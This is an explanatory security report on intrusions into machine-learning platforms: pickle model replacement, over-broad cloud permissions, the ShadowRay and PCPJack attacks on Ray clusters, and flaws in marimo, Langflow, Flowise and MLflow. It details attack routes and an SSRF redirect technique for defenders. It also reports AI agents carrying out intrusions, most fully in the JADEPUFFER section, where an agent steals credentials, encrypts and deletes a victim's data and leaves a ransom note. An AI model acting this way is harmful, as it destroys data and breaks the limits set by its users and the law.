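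The intruder does not have to change the registry entry, because it points to a location in storage and the altered file has the same location as the original. Anyone who looks up the model sees the version number and training run they expect. The bank's "champion" label, for instance, would still be attached to the version its data scientists had approved, even though the file had changed. The company could discover the change by comparing the file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents) with one taken when the model was approved.

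Hawkins's demonstration replaced the whole model file, so the model would have stopped making predictions, and the client would probably have noticed. An intruder can instead add the command to the existing model and leave its predictions unchanged. Testing the model's accuracy before deployment would not reveal the added command, and it would help the intruder because loading the file for the test runs the command.

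The team carried out a similar replacement in Azure ML, starting with device code phishing. Microsoft lets people log in on devices without a proper keyboard, such as meeting-room screens, by typing a short code into a web page on another device. The intruder requests such a code and persuades the victim to enter it. The web page is genuine and the victim may complete multi-factor authentication as usual, but this logs in the intruder's device. The testers obtained an access token for a data scientist's account this way. With it, they downloaded a model, added a command to its pickle file and uploaded it again.

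The attack path ran from the data scientist's account through the stored model to the deployment endpoint, the machine that runs the model for other programs. On that machine, an intruder can read the data users send to the model, change its answers or look for credentials to other parts of the company's cloud.

It is less certain how far the testers took this with clients. Hawkins advises anyone repeating the test to run it outside production, to avoid harming the business. If his own team followed that advice, some of its replaced models may have run only on test systems. A production machine that loaded the same file would still run the same command, but a client's checks between testing and production might have caught the file first.

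### The permissions these attacks need

For three of the four SageMaker scenarios, Hawkins lists the minimum permissions an intruder's keys must have. They are managed policies, sets of permissions that Amazon writes and customers attach to their users and programs. The table's last column summarises what AWS says each policy covers.

| Attack on SageMaker | Minimum permissions according to IBM | What they allow |
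|---|---|---|
| Altering training code in a repository | none listed; the testers used a repository token | changes to the company's code |
| Adding a start-up script to a notebook | AmazonSageMakerFullAccess | managing almost everything in SageMaker; reading, changing and deleting files in buckets with "sagemaker" in their name; reading some stored passwords |
| Copying a model | AmazonSageMakerReadOnly and AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess | viewing SageMaker's contents; reading files in every bucket |
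| Replacing a model | AmazonSageMakerReadOnly and AmazonS3FullAccess | viewing SageMaker's contents; reading, changing and deleting files in every bucket |

To replace a model, an intruder needs only read access to SageMaker itself and write access to the storage that holds the model. A company could restrict who may edit its model registry and still be open to this attack if a backup program or data-processing job can write to all its buckets. The people who review access to the machine-learning platform might never look at that program or job.

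The two storage policies also grant much more access than the attacks require. AWS's *AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess* covers every bucket in the account, and *AmazonS3FullAccess* allows every storage operation on all of them. A bank that used the read-only policy to let a data scientist fetch models would also let them read any customer records in the same account. Amazon recommends granting only the permissions the task requires, but notes that writing such a policy takes time and expertise, which is presumably why many customers choose a ready-made one.

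IBM's "minimum" therefore means the smallest suitable managed policies, and an intruder can succeed with fewer permissions. Grzelak needed only the permissions to stop, change and start a notebook and to create a start-up script. Copying or replacing a model should require access only to the bucket that holds it. Removing the broad policies in the table limits the damage a thief can do with a stolen key, but a company still has to check who holds these narrower permissions.

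AmazonSageMakerFullAccess may be enough for all three attacks in some companies. The name of SageMaker's default bucket starts with "sagemaker", and the policy lets its holder read and change files in any bucket whose name contains that word. If a team keeps its models there, a key with this policy alone should let an intruder copy and replace them. IBM does not list this combination, but it follows from the text of the policy.

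Many notebooks probably have that policy themselves. Execution roles created through SageMaker's web console include AmazonSageMakerFullAccess by default, according to AWS's *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker?*, so the person who set up a notebook may not have known that it could manage others. An intruder who controls one such notebook could add start-up scripts to other people's notebooks and gain the rights of their roles as well.

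Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reports that SageMaker's quick set-up option previously created a role that could read and write every bucket in the account. To test what an attacker could do with such a role, Aqua's researchers published a malicious model on Hugging Face and loaded it into SageMaker, which ran a script that came with the model. The setting in the transformers library that blocks such code did not stop the script, because SageMaker ran it directly. The script then altered the files of Glue, Amazon's data-processing service, so that Glue's next jobs would expose their credentials.

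That test began in SageMaker and moved from there to Glue. Aqua Security explains that an intruder could go further and become an administrator of the whole account by changing the templates a company uses to build its cloud systems. These templates are also in storage buckets, and administrators often run them with their own extensive rights. Amazon narrowed SageMaker's default role after Aqua Security reported the problem, but it told affected customers by email that they had to restrict their existing roles themselves, so some of the old roles are probably still in use.

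Azure ML has the same problem. Orca Security found that it keeps automatically created scripts for its training pipelines in a linked storage account. Someone who can change those scripts can run code with the identity of the machine that executes them. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes how excessive storage permissions can also let someone run code in notebooks. On both Amazon's platform and Azure, permission to write to certain storage locations can amount to permission to run programs, and an administrator who grants it may think they are only letting someone save files.

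### Azure ML, BigML and Vertex AI

Hawkins and his colleague Chris Thompson had published an earlier study, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, in January 2025. It covered Azure ML, Google's Vertex AI and BigML, a smaller company's platform. They say that nobody had publicly described such attacks with stolen credentials before. They present their three cases as examples of what an intruder could do and don't say that the team had carried them out for clients. The study is therefore good evidence of how the platforms work but weaker evidence about real companies.

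The Azure ML example, like the later replacement scenario, starts with device code phishing against a data scientist, but it ends with the theft of models. With the token from the phishing, the attacker can download any model that the data scientist can.

In the BigML example, the intruder finds an API key (a credential that programs use to log in) in a public code repository, then uses it to access the company's BigML account and download its private datasets. The attack involves no lateral movement because BigML is both the entry point and the target. BigML's keys don't expire, so a key that an employee accidentally published years ago still works unless someone has replaced it. BigML also offers keys with narrower rights, which would limit a company's losses if one leaked.

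The Vertex AI example is closest to the route that ended in the MLflow registry. An employee opens a phishing message and runs a program that gives the intruder control of the computer. The intruder gains higher privileges in Active Directory and moves to the workstation of a machine-learning engineer. The engineer uses Google's command-line program, which stores access tokens on the workstation, and the intruder copies them. This route is shorter than the one to MLflow because the tokens work for Vertex AI directly, so the intruder doesn't have to search a notebook for another password.

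The intruder can then take any model in Vertex AI that the engineer can access. Vertex AI first exports the model to a storage location in Google's cloud, and the intruder downloads it from there. The tokens stolen from the engineer's workstation must therefore give access to both the model and a suitable storage location.

A later academic survey, *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), cites this study as showing that the three platforms "are vulnerable to attacks by adversaries with valid credentials". Almost any system will give its data to someone who logs in as an authorised user, so this doesn't mean the platforms have a defect their makers should fix. The makers can help by letting keys expire and by offering narrower permissions. But in these examples, the intruder got the credentials from a public repository, a deceived employee or a computer the customer managed, none of which the platform's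 maker controls.

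## Ray computing clusters: the ShadowRay campaigns and the PCPJack worm

IBM's testers needed a valid password, key or token for every route they took. Ray, a program for running computations on many machines at once, had no login of its own until November 2025, so an intruder only needed a network connection to it. Attackers have exploited this since at least September 2023, mainly to mine cryptocurrency on clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. PCPJack, a worm that became known in April 2026, can also spread from an ordinary web server to Ray clusters inside a company's network.

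### How Ray runs its users' code

Ray is open-source software that divides computing work among machines, which is useful when a model is too large for one machine's memory or when training needs many graphics processors. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, has named Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as users. A Ray cluster has a head node, which manages the work, and worker nodes, which carry out most of it. If the bank trained its fraud model on Ray, a data scientist would send the training program to the head node, and Ray would divide the work among the machines.

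An intruder would submit the program through Ray's Jobs API, which accepts work from other computers. The API shares a network port with Ray's dashboard, the web page that shows what the cluster is doing. A job can be any Python program or operating-system command, whether or not it involves machine learning, and Ray runs them all in the same way. The *Security* page of Ray's documentation warns that anybody who can reach the port can run whatever code they like on the cluster.

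Ray doesn't isolate jobs from one another either. When several teams share a cluster, an intruder who submits one job may be able to interfere with everyone else's and read the credentials they use. Ray's documentation tells companies to set up separate clusters for work that needs isolation.

### The dispute over the missing login

In late 2023, researchers at several organisations, including the security company Bishop Fox, reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the Jobs API required no login. Anyscale said this was not a vulnerability or even a bug.

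Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that because Ray exists to run the code people send it, the protection has to come from the network around the cluster, which must keep untrusted machines out. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much. It still accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login as an extra layer.

Oligo Security, whose software detects attacks on running applications, objected that people don't use Ray as Anyscale intended. Many setup templates on GitHub made the dashboard available on all of a machine's network interfaces, which could expose it to the internet. Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting. The industry experts Oligo asked had not heard of the Jobs API or the reported flaw.

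The dispute also made the flaw harder to notice, because many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries. A company could scan its systems and get no warning. After an update in December 2025, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, still carried the label "disputed", which records the disagreement without settling it.

Anyscale described the software's behaviour correctly, and a company that followed its instructions was protected from strangers on the internet. But the attacks Oligo discovered show that many owners had not followed them. This protection does not extend to an intruder already inside the network, because every machine there is in effect authorised to submit work, as Saglam (2026) acknowledges for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*.

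### The login that Ray has added

Anyscale announced the promised feature two years later (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, can require a token, a secret that all of a cluster's machines and users share, and reject requests without one. However, the feature was off by default, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave that default a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Saglam, the feature was still optional in August 2026.

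Whether Ray turns on token authentication by default depends on the version and on how the owner starts the cluster. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for clusters that a script starts on the user's own machine. When someone starts a head node by hand, Ray turns it on only if the machine already has a token; otherwise the cluster starts without a login and Ray logs a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, and in mid-November 2026 the documentation told users to prepare for this before upgrading. A cluster of several machines on an older version therefore accepts jobs from anyone who can connect, unless its owner has turned on token authentication or put another login system in front.

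Ray stores the token unencrypted in a file in the user's home directory, and the token doesn't expire. An intruder who has compromised a web server elsewhere in the company can't submit jobs without the token, but one on a data scientist's laptop can copy the file. Ray's developers still tell users to keep clusters in a controlled network.

A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, exposed people who ran Ray only on their own computers. If they opened a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari, the page could make the browser treat the attacker's website and the local copy of Ray as the same site. The browser would then pass the attacker's commands to Ray. This could give outsiders a foothold on a developer's machine even if they couldn't connect to it directly. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three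 days to deal with it. Saglam doesn't describe any victims or say what the attackers did afterwards.

### The 2024 ShadowRay campaign

Oligo's researchers revealed the first attacks exploiting Ray's missing login in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected. The attackers got in through Ray itself by looking for clusters on the internet and submitting jobs to them, as a legitimate user would.

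Ray's dashboard shows past jobs, so the researchers could read many of the attackers' commands. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners and copied password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords, which they could try to crack). They had also opened reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine to the attacker's that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The oldest reverse shell dated from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the flaw became public.

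Oligo also listed what else was within the attackers' reach.

| What Oligo found on the clusters | What an attacker could have done with it |
|---|---|
| Passwords for production databases | downloaded whole databases and, on some machines, altered or encrypted them |
| Private SSH keys, used to log in to other machines | moved to machines built from the same template |
| Hugging Face tokens | replaced models in the company's repositories |
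| OpenAI tokens | used up the company's credit |
| Stripe tokens | taken money from payment accounts |
| Slack tokens | read the company's messages or posted new ones |
| Administrator rights in Kubernetes | stolen stored passwords and infected other programs |
| Production models, including one that was answering a user's query | copied the models or changed their answers |

Oligo doesn't report that the attackers did anything listed in the right-hand column. The attackers could have used the keys and database passwords to get from Ray into the rest of a company's systems, but the researchers did not track whether they did. The strongest evidence is of cryptocurrency mining, for which the attackers wanted the clusters' processors.

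The size of the campaign is uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and also hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. Censys' *March 28, 2024* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts shortly after Oligo's report appeared. These figures may be compatible, since an internet scan might detect only one machine in a large cluster, and some owners may already have closed off their clusters. Oligo also estimated that all the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, but this is not an estimate of losses.

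Anyscale described the clusters as misconfigured and released a free tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside. The company did not change its view of the flaw.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign that exploited the same missing login. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes it to new attackers who called themselves IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

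The attackers first sent a small job to many addresses. Any cluster that ran it contacted a server they were watching, so they could see where their code would work. They then submitted a job that listed all the machines in the cluster and used Ray's scheduling feature to run malware on each of them. They needed no further password or flaw to do this. Anyone who can submit a job to a Ray cluster therefore controls all of it.

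Infected clusters also searched the internet for other open Ray dashboards and attacked them. This spread the campaign from one organisation to another, so it was not lateral movement. Egress control could have stopped an infected cluster from attacking others.

Mining was again the main purpose, and the attackers tried to hide it. They named their programs after ordinary system processes and limited some of them to about 60% of a cluster's processors. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed no graphics processor activity while a program was using almost 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. But Oligo also saw clusters with their processors running at close to 100%. Several groups were competing for the same machines, and the malware shut down rival miners.

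The attackers kept their malware on GitLab, and infected machines checked there for a new version every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after a report from Oligo, and five days later the attackers were using GitHub. After GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they set up a new account within two hours. The researchers believed a language model had written parts of the code because it contained superfluous comments.

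Oligo reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. It acknowledges that some of these servers were honeypots, and it doesn't say how many clusters the attackers compromised. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

Besides mining cryptocurrency, the attackers ran a tool to overload specific websites. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers also stole a MySQL login from a cluster's environment variables and settings files, which gave full control of a production application's database. An intruder could have used the login to move from Ray into that database, but there is no report that anyone did.

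Some of the compromised machines held a company's own models, and one was connected to a network drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied all of this, but the researchers don't say that they did. A company in that position would have to assume its files were copied unless its records of outgoing traffic showed otherwise.

### PCPJack: from a web server to a Ray cluster

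Both ShadowRay campaigns attacked Ray clusters that were exposed to the internet. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm that can also reach clusters that aren't exposed. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, found the worm on 28 April 2026 while searching VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. The worm is named PCPJack because it starts by deleting the tools of TeamPCP, a criminal group. The researchers suspect that a former member of the group is behind it but have no proof.

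PCPJack can break in through ordinary web software. It downloads lists of website names from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and tries to exploit five known flaws on those sites. The flaws are in products such as Next.js, a framework for building websites, and add-ons for the publishing system WordPress. A company can be infected through an outdated website even if it keeps all its machine-learning tools off the internet.

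On the infected server, the worm collects passwords and keys from settings files and environment variables. It searches the history of code repositories, which can still contain secrets that a programmer has deleted. It can also find SSH keys, credentials from Amazon's metadata service, Kubernetes service account tokens and cryptocurrency wallets.

A separate part of the worm then looks for other systems that the server can reach.

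| System | What PCPJack does from inside the network |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes | uses the service account token of the infected Pod to search other containers and read stored secrets; tries to break out onto the underlying machine |
| Docker, which runs containers | searches every container for credentials; can also break out onto the underlying machine |
| Redis, a database | reads entries whose names suggest passwords or keys; schedules the installation of the worm |
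| MongoDB, a database | searches the databases for credentials |
| Ray | submits a job that collects credentials and installs the worm |
| Machines that accept SSH logins | tries the stolen keys and installs the worm |

The worm recognises a Ray cluster by its port. If the cluster doesn't require a token, the worm can submit its job without using the credentials it has stolen. At the bank, the worm could enter through an outdated WordPress add-on and reach the cluster that trains the fraud model, if the web server can connect to that cluster. The cluster would then be a waypoint, because the copy of the worm installed there can look for other systems. PCPJack also scans cloud providers' addresses for exposed Ray clusters, and a cluster infected that way would be the entry point.

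SentinelLABS worked out these routes from the worm's code, much of which was on the attacker's server. The researchers don't describe any company where the worm went from a web server to a Ray cluster, or say how many victims there were. The attacker was distributing the worm when SentinelLABS examined it, so it probably infected some systems.

The types of credentials the worm collects hint at the attacker's motive. It sorts them into logins for cloud accounts, databases, GitHub, Slack, bulk email services, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. One of the exchanges is FTX, which went bankrupt in 2022, so the attacker may have reused an old list. SentinelLABS expects the attacker to make money from spam, fraud, extortion or the sale of stolen logins.

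Keys for OpenAI and Anthropic appear only in a second set of tools on the same server, and those tools spread by SSH, not through Ray. But the worm itself copies environment variables that contain API keys, so it would probably pick up a model provider's key on a Ray cluster.

Neither set of tools mines cryptocurrency, which is unusual for attacks of this kind. SentinelLABS also mentions no search for models or training data. A Ray cluster is useful to this attacker for its credentials and the systems it can reach, not for its graphics processors. An owner who watches only for unusual processor use might have caught a ShadowRay miner but could easily miss PCPJack.

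Some ordinary precautions work against PCPJack. When the worm searches Kubernetes containers, it can't get Amazon credentials from the metadata service if the company enforces the service's second version, apparently because it doesn't request the session token that version requires. SentinelLABS also advises requiring a login for Docker and Kubernetes even when they are not on the internet, and the same reasoning applies to Ray. A Ray cluster with token authentication should reject the worm's job, because the job SentinelLABS describes includes no token. A later version of the worm might get around this, since PCPJack already searches users' home directories for secrets and Ray keeps its token there.

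## Notebook and workflow-builder servers: marimo, Langflow and Flowise

Attackers can use notebook servers and workflow builders to collect credentials and reach other systems, as PCPJack does with Ray. marimo is an open-source Python notebook similar to Jupyter. Langflow and Flowise let users build AI applications by connecting ready-made blocks, such as a language model, a document search and a company database. All three run code where it can reach logins for other systems, so an intruder may be able to go straight on to a database or a cloud account.

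Most of the detailed evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that show what attackers try to do but not how many companies they harm. The main source is Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks in the cloud. It doesn't always say whether the systems in its reports were honeypots.

### The missing check in marimo

marimo has a built-in terminal, where users can type operating-system commands in the browser and run them on the server. The developers had programmed marimo to check a user's login before opening other connections of this type, but had left the check out for the terminal, according to the maintainers' advisory, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes. Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore open a terminal with all the rights of the marimo program.

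JFrog would class CVE-2026-39987 as an implementation flaw, because marimo's developers intended the terminal to run commands only for users who had logged in. Setting a password did not protect owners. The flaw affected version 0.20.4 and earlier, and the developers fixed it in version 0.23.0.

The maintainers published their advisory on 8 April 2026 at 21:50 UTC. Sysdig set up vulnerable marimo servers as honeypots within hours (*Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*, 2026). The first attack on them came at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Sysdig could only time attacks on its own servers, so attackers may have reached others sooner.

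Nobody had published a working exploit by then, but the advisory identified the unprotected connection and explained what was missing, which was enough information to build one. Sysdig suspects that attackers use AI to turn advisories into exploits, but it has no direct evidence of that in this case and thought the attacker's later steps were manual.

The flaw also had no CVE number at the time of the first attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates from 17:16 UTC on 9 April, almost ten hours later. A company whose scanner looks for CVE numbers would have had no warning until then. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, according to another database, GCVE (2026).

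The attacker first ran a short test to confirm that commands worked, then returned two minutes later to explore the server. In a third session, the attacker read a settings file containing AWS keys and other secrets and searched for SSH keys. Sysdig says the theft took less than three minutes, but this counts only the third session, and the attacker read the file about 13 minutes after first connecting. The keys were fake, and the attacker installed nothing on the server. Another 125 IP addresses probed the honeypots in the first 12 hours without exploiting the flaw.

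### From the notebook to PostgreSQL and Redis

Sysdig kept its honeypots running, and its director of threat research reports 662 exploit events on them from 11 to 14 April (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-39987 update*). An event is a single recorded action, and one attacker accounted for 195 of them. Clark gives the number of source addresses as 11 in one place and 12 in another, and doesn't name any real victim. The events therefore show how about a dozen attackers behaved on decoys, not how many companies they broke into.

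The attackers most often searched the environment variables, looking for words such as "key", "secret" and "token", and for "OpenAI", "Anthropic" and the names of databases. One attacker looked only for cloud credentials, while another read settings files and SSH keys in four sessions. Neither installed malware, and Clark thinks they meant to sell the credentials or use them later.

On 13 April, one attacker used a stolen login to move from the notebook to a PostgreSQL database. The attacker had spent much of a session of more than three hours trying and failing to open a reverse shell, in more than 15 ways, before finding the database's address and login in an environment variable. The database was also a decoy. In five minutes, the attacker ran nine queries to find out which tables it contained and how it was set up.

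Clark doesn't explain why the reverse shells failed. If a firewall blocked them, it still let the notebook connect to the database. Egress control can't prevent an intruder from moving from a notebook to a database this way, and segmentation can't either if the notebook needs the database. At the bank, a database account that could read only the tables needed for the fraud model would at least have limited the loss.

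The next day, another attacker used a password from a marimo settings file to get into a server running Redis, a database that programs often use for temporary data. The attacker worked from five IP addresses at once and copied every entry in all 16 of the server's databases. The entries included the results of background tasks and an administrator's session token, which can be used in place of a password. The Redis server was almost certainly a decoy, because its password came from a honeypot, though Clark doesn't call it one.

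In both cases, the intruders entered through the marimo server and went from there to the databases. The stolen logins were a normal part of the notebook's set-up, like the MLflow password that IBM's testers found in a notebook.

On 12 April, a third attacker tried to install a remote-control program from Hugging Face. The attacker had stored it in a Space, a page where users normally host AI applications, and given it the name of a genuine Kubernetes tool. Clark points out that scanners for malicious models would not find it, because the Space contained no model. The address also had a clean reputation. A company that lets its notebooks download anything from Hugging Face would not have blocked the program.

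### An AI agent's route to an internal database

On 10 May, an intruder used the same marimo flaw to get much further. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes this as the first intrusion Sysdig had recorded that was driven by an AI agent. The intruder took two cloud credentials from the notebook server and used one to retrieve an SSH key from Secrets Manager, Amazon's cloud service for storing passwords and keys. The key gave access to a bastion, a server through which administrators reach a company's internal machines. A file on the bastion contained the password for an internal PostgreSQL database.

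marimo was the entry point, the cloud account and the bastion were waypoints, and the database was the target. The intruder didn't exploit any further flaw after marimo. Each system supplied the credential for the next. Storing the SSH key in Secrets Manager was good practice, but it didn't help because the notebook's cloud credentials could read it.

The intruder also disguised where the requests came from. Within 22 seconds, Amazon's cloud received 12 requests from 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world. An alarm that counts requests from each address would have detected almost nothing unusual.

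Clark bases the case for an AI agent on the commands. The intruder limited the length of many results and put separators between them, which would help a program read them and choose its next step. A note in Chinese, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands while sessions were running from six addresses. Clark also argues that the intruder guessed the names of the database's tables. This is less convincing, because the intruder had requested a list of tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the names from it. A careful programmer might have done any of these things, as Clark partly accepts, but together they make an AI agent likely.

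Clark doesn't say whether these systems were decoys or belonged to a Sysdig customer. Sysdig recorded every command, but it could have done so in either case. The intrusion is therefore good evidence of what an AI agent can do after a break-in, but it isn't a confirmed loss at a real company.

### JADEPUFFER's attack through Langflow

In July 2026, Sysdig described an extortion operation it called JADEPUFFER. According to Clark (2026), an AI agent carried it out from start to finish. The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a Langflow server run Python code on it. In May 2025, CISA had listed the flaw as exploited, and updating to Langflow 1.3.0 would have fixed it.

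The agent searched the Langflow server for model-provider and cloud account keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database, which contained stored credentials and user records. It then scanned the internal network and found MinIO, a program for running an artifact store on a company's own machines, which still had its default password. The store contained backups and machine-learning files, but the agent targeted files whose names suggested passwords and took a set of access keys.

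The damage was on another internet-exposed server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings of a company's other programs. The agent logged in to MySQL with an administrator's password. Sysdig didn't see it steal the password and doesn't know where it came from, so the operator may have supplied it beforehand.

The recorded commands show that the agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos and deleted the originals and the record of earlier versions. It left a ransom note, then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data had been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The agent had displayed the encryption key once without saving or sending it. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying the ransom.

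The payment might have gone to a stranger. The Bitcoin address in the note is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the language model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address belongs to an active wallet, and Clark can't rule out that the wallet was the operator's.

The evidence for an AI agent is stronger in this intrusion than in the marimo one. The code was full of explanations of why each step was worthwhile, including which databases were most valuable. When a login to Nacos failed, the agent took 31 seconds to work out a likely cause and send a corrected version, which succeeded. It also responded sensibly to text the researchers had planted.

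That planted text suggests that the Langflow server was a honeypot, although Clark doesn't say so directly. Clark calls the MySQL machine a production server and its owner a victim, so the destroyed data was probably real. If both inferences are right, the two servers belonged to different organisations. The agent's search of the Langflow server's surroundings would then be a test of lateral movement on a decoy, and the attack on MySQL would not be lateral movement. The agent got in through Langflow and attacked the MySQL server from there.

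### Ransomware for stored models

After Sysdig published its findings, the agent again entered through the same Langflow server, this time targeting files on the host machine with a program designed to encrypt them. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, calls the program ENCFORGE and attributes it to the same operator because its ransom note gives the same email address.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including PyTorch models, pickle and safetensors files, training datasets and the indexes that applications use to search embeddings. The list also includes many ordinary file types, so it doesn't prove on its own that the operator was targeting models. Clark's better evidence is the program's help text, which uses two model formats as its example of file types an attacker might want to add. Using safetensors protects a company from code hidden in a model file, but doesn't stop an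 intruder from encrypting the file.

The agent found that the container running Langflow could send commands to Docker. It then tried to download ENCFORGE into the container, but the download failed. In less than five and a half minutes, the agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts to get from the container to the host. Langflow doesn't need access to Docker, so removing that access would have closed this route.

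Clark doesn't report that the agent encrypted any models. The last script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE from the container to the host, but the earlier download had left no file to copy. The researchers obtained the program from the attacker's server. JADEPUFFER therefore shows that someone has built a program to encrypt stored models and tried to use it, but not that a company has lost a model this way.

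The new program would be more useful for extortion than the earlier method. It locks its encryption key with a second key that the operator can keep, so the operator could restore the files of a victim who paid. It has no function for sending files elsewhere, so the threat works only if the victim has no usable copy.

Clark says that encrypted models often can't be restored, and estimates that rebuilding one customised model costs between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and staff time. The estimate applies to owners without a recent backup, because a company that has one can restore a model like any other file. Clark recommends keeping copies that are offline or that nobody can alter, and not letting the Langflow account read the folders where models are stored. The bank would also need a separate copy of its training data, because it could not retrain the fraud model without the payment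 records.

### Sekoia's Flowise decoy

In October 2026, the security company Sekoia described an attack on a Flowise server that it had set up as a honeypot. The attacker stole the server's credentials and then tried to use its AI agent to help plan attacks, giving it real information gathered about possible victims during reconnaissance to analyse.

The decoy was both the entry point and a target, because Sekoia's attacker wanted its AI agent's analysis, which could help with attacks on other organisations. Attackers on Wiz's honeypots had instead used AI agents to run commands on the server. On a real server, the owner would pay for the model's work.

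This misuse could be hard to notice because it needs no malware, and the requests reach the model provider from the owner's server with the owner's key, as ordinary requests do. To detect it, the owner would have to read what people were asking the agent, or at least notice an unexpected rise in the bill. Sekoia also warns that platforms like Flowise connect language models to company databases and tools. An intruder might get company data from an agent with such connections by asking an ordinary question, without needing a database password.

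### How quickly the intruders moved

Sysdig's records contain enough times to separate the moves from the pauses between them.

| Intrusion | Interval | Time | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| marimo, 9 April | first connection to reading the credentials | 13 minutes | honeypot |
| marimo, 10 May | first connection to copying the database | 69 minutes | not stated |
| marimo, 10 May | first use of the stolen cloud key to copying the database | just under 6 minutes | not stated |
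| JADEPUFFER, first attack | failed login to corrected attempt | 31 seconds | apparently a real victim |
| JADEPUFFER, return | first to last script for leaving the container | under 5½ minutes | probably a honeypot |

Clark says that the intrusion of 10 May took less than an hour, but the timestamps in the same account add up to 69 minutes. Sysdig recorded no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the marimo session and the first use of the cloud key. A company that had noticed the theft and cancelled the key during that pause would have stopped the intruder at the notebook. Once the intruder started using the key, the rest of the intrusion took less than six minutes, too little time for most security teams to understand an alert and respond. In the Flowise case, the AI agent was already on the server, so the attacker could misuse it without moving to another system.

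Attackers may move faster in honeypots than they would elsewhere, because the owners put credentials where an attacker is likely to look and nobody interrupts the attack. The attacker of 13 April spent hours on reverse shells before trying the database login, so some delays come from the attacker's own choices. An AI agent can shorten such delays by correcting its mistakes in seconds, although the intruders who reached PostgreSQL and Redis in April apparently did so without one.

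Owners also have little time to install a patch. Sysdig saw attackers exploit a newer Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, again without a published exploit, and the marimo flaw in under 10 hours. But JADEPUFFER was still trying the old Langflow flaw in July 2026, more than a year after CISA's warning, presumably because some owners had never installed the update.

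## The MLflow flaw exploited in August 2026

IBM's testers took models from an MLflow server with a password they had found in a notebook. In August 2026, attackers began exploiting an MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-64849, that can also give them the server's cloud credentials. They need no password if the owner has not turned on MLflow's login. The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, is a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which the attacker gets MLflow to contact the cloud provider's metadata service and then reads the reply. The damage depends largely on what the company allows the server to do in its cloud.

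### A check on the first address only

MLflow can notify other programs when its model registry changes. A user registers a web address, called a webhook, and MLflow sends a message there when, for example, someone adds a model. The bank could use a webhook to start its tests whenever a new version of the fraud model arrives. MLflow also has a test function, which sends a trial message and shows the user the reply.

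A server that contacts any address its users choose is likely to be vulnerable to SSRF. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an earlier flaw in the webhook feature, where MLflow did not check the address. The developers added a check in version 3.10.0, according to their advisory on the new flaw, which Endor Labs' *MLflow* reproduces. The check required webhooks to use an encrypted connection and a public internet address, so MLflow rejected the address of the metadata service.

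However, MLflow checked only the address the user entered. A website can answer a request with a redirect, which is an instruction to fetch a different address, and MLflow followed redirects without checking where they led.

To exploit this, an attacker registers a webhook for a website they control. MLflow accepts the address because it is public and uses an encrypted connection. When the attacker runs the test function, MLflow contacts the website, which redirects the request to the metadata service of the cloud machine MLflow runs on. Because the request comes from the machine itself, the metadata service may reply with temporary credentials for the tracker's workload identity. MLflow includes the reply in the test result, where the attacker can read it. The attacker can then use the credentials on another computer to do whatever the identity is allowed to do, and can repeat the test to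 get new ones when they expire.

Many SSRF flaws let an attacker make a server send a request but don't reveal the reply. MLflow's ordinary webhook messages would have given an attacker only that limited ability, but the test function made the flaw far more useful.

Another type of redirect preserves the original message, so an attacker could also send commands to internal services. The advisory's examples include stopping a container and shutting down an application. An attacker could therefore do damage even through a tracker that has no cloud credentials.

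The advisory's demonstration used MLflow 3.13.0 with a local stand-in for the metadata service because the tester had no cloud deployment. It showed that MLflow would return data from an internal address. Whether a real metadata service would return credentials depends on how its owner has configured it.

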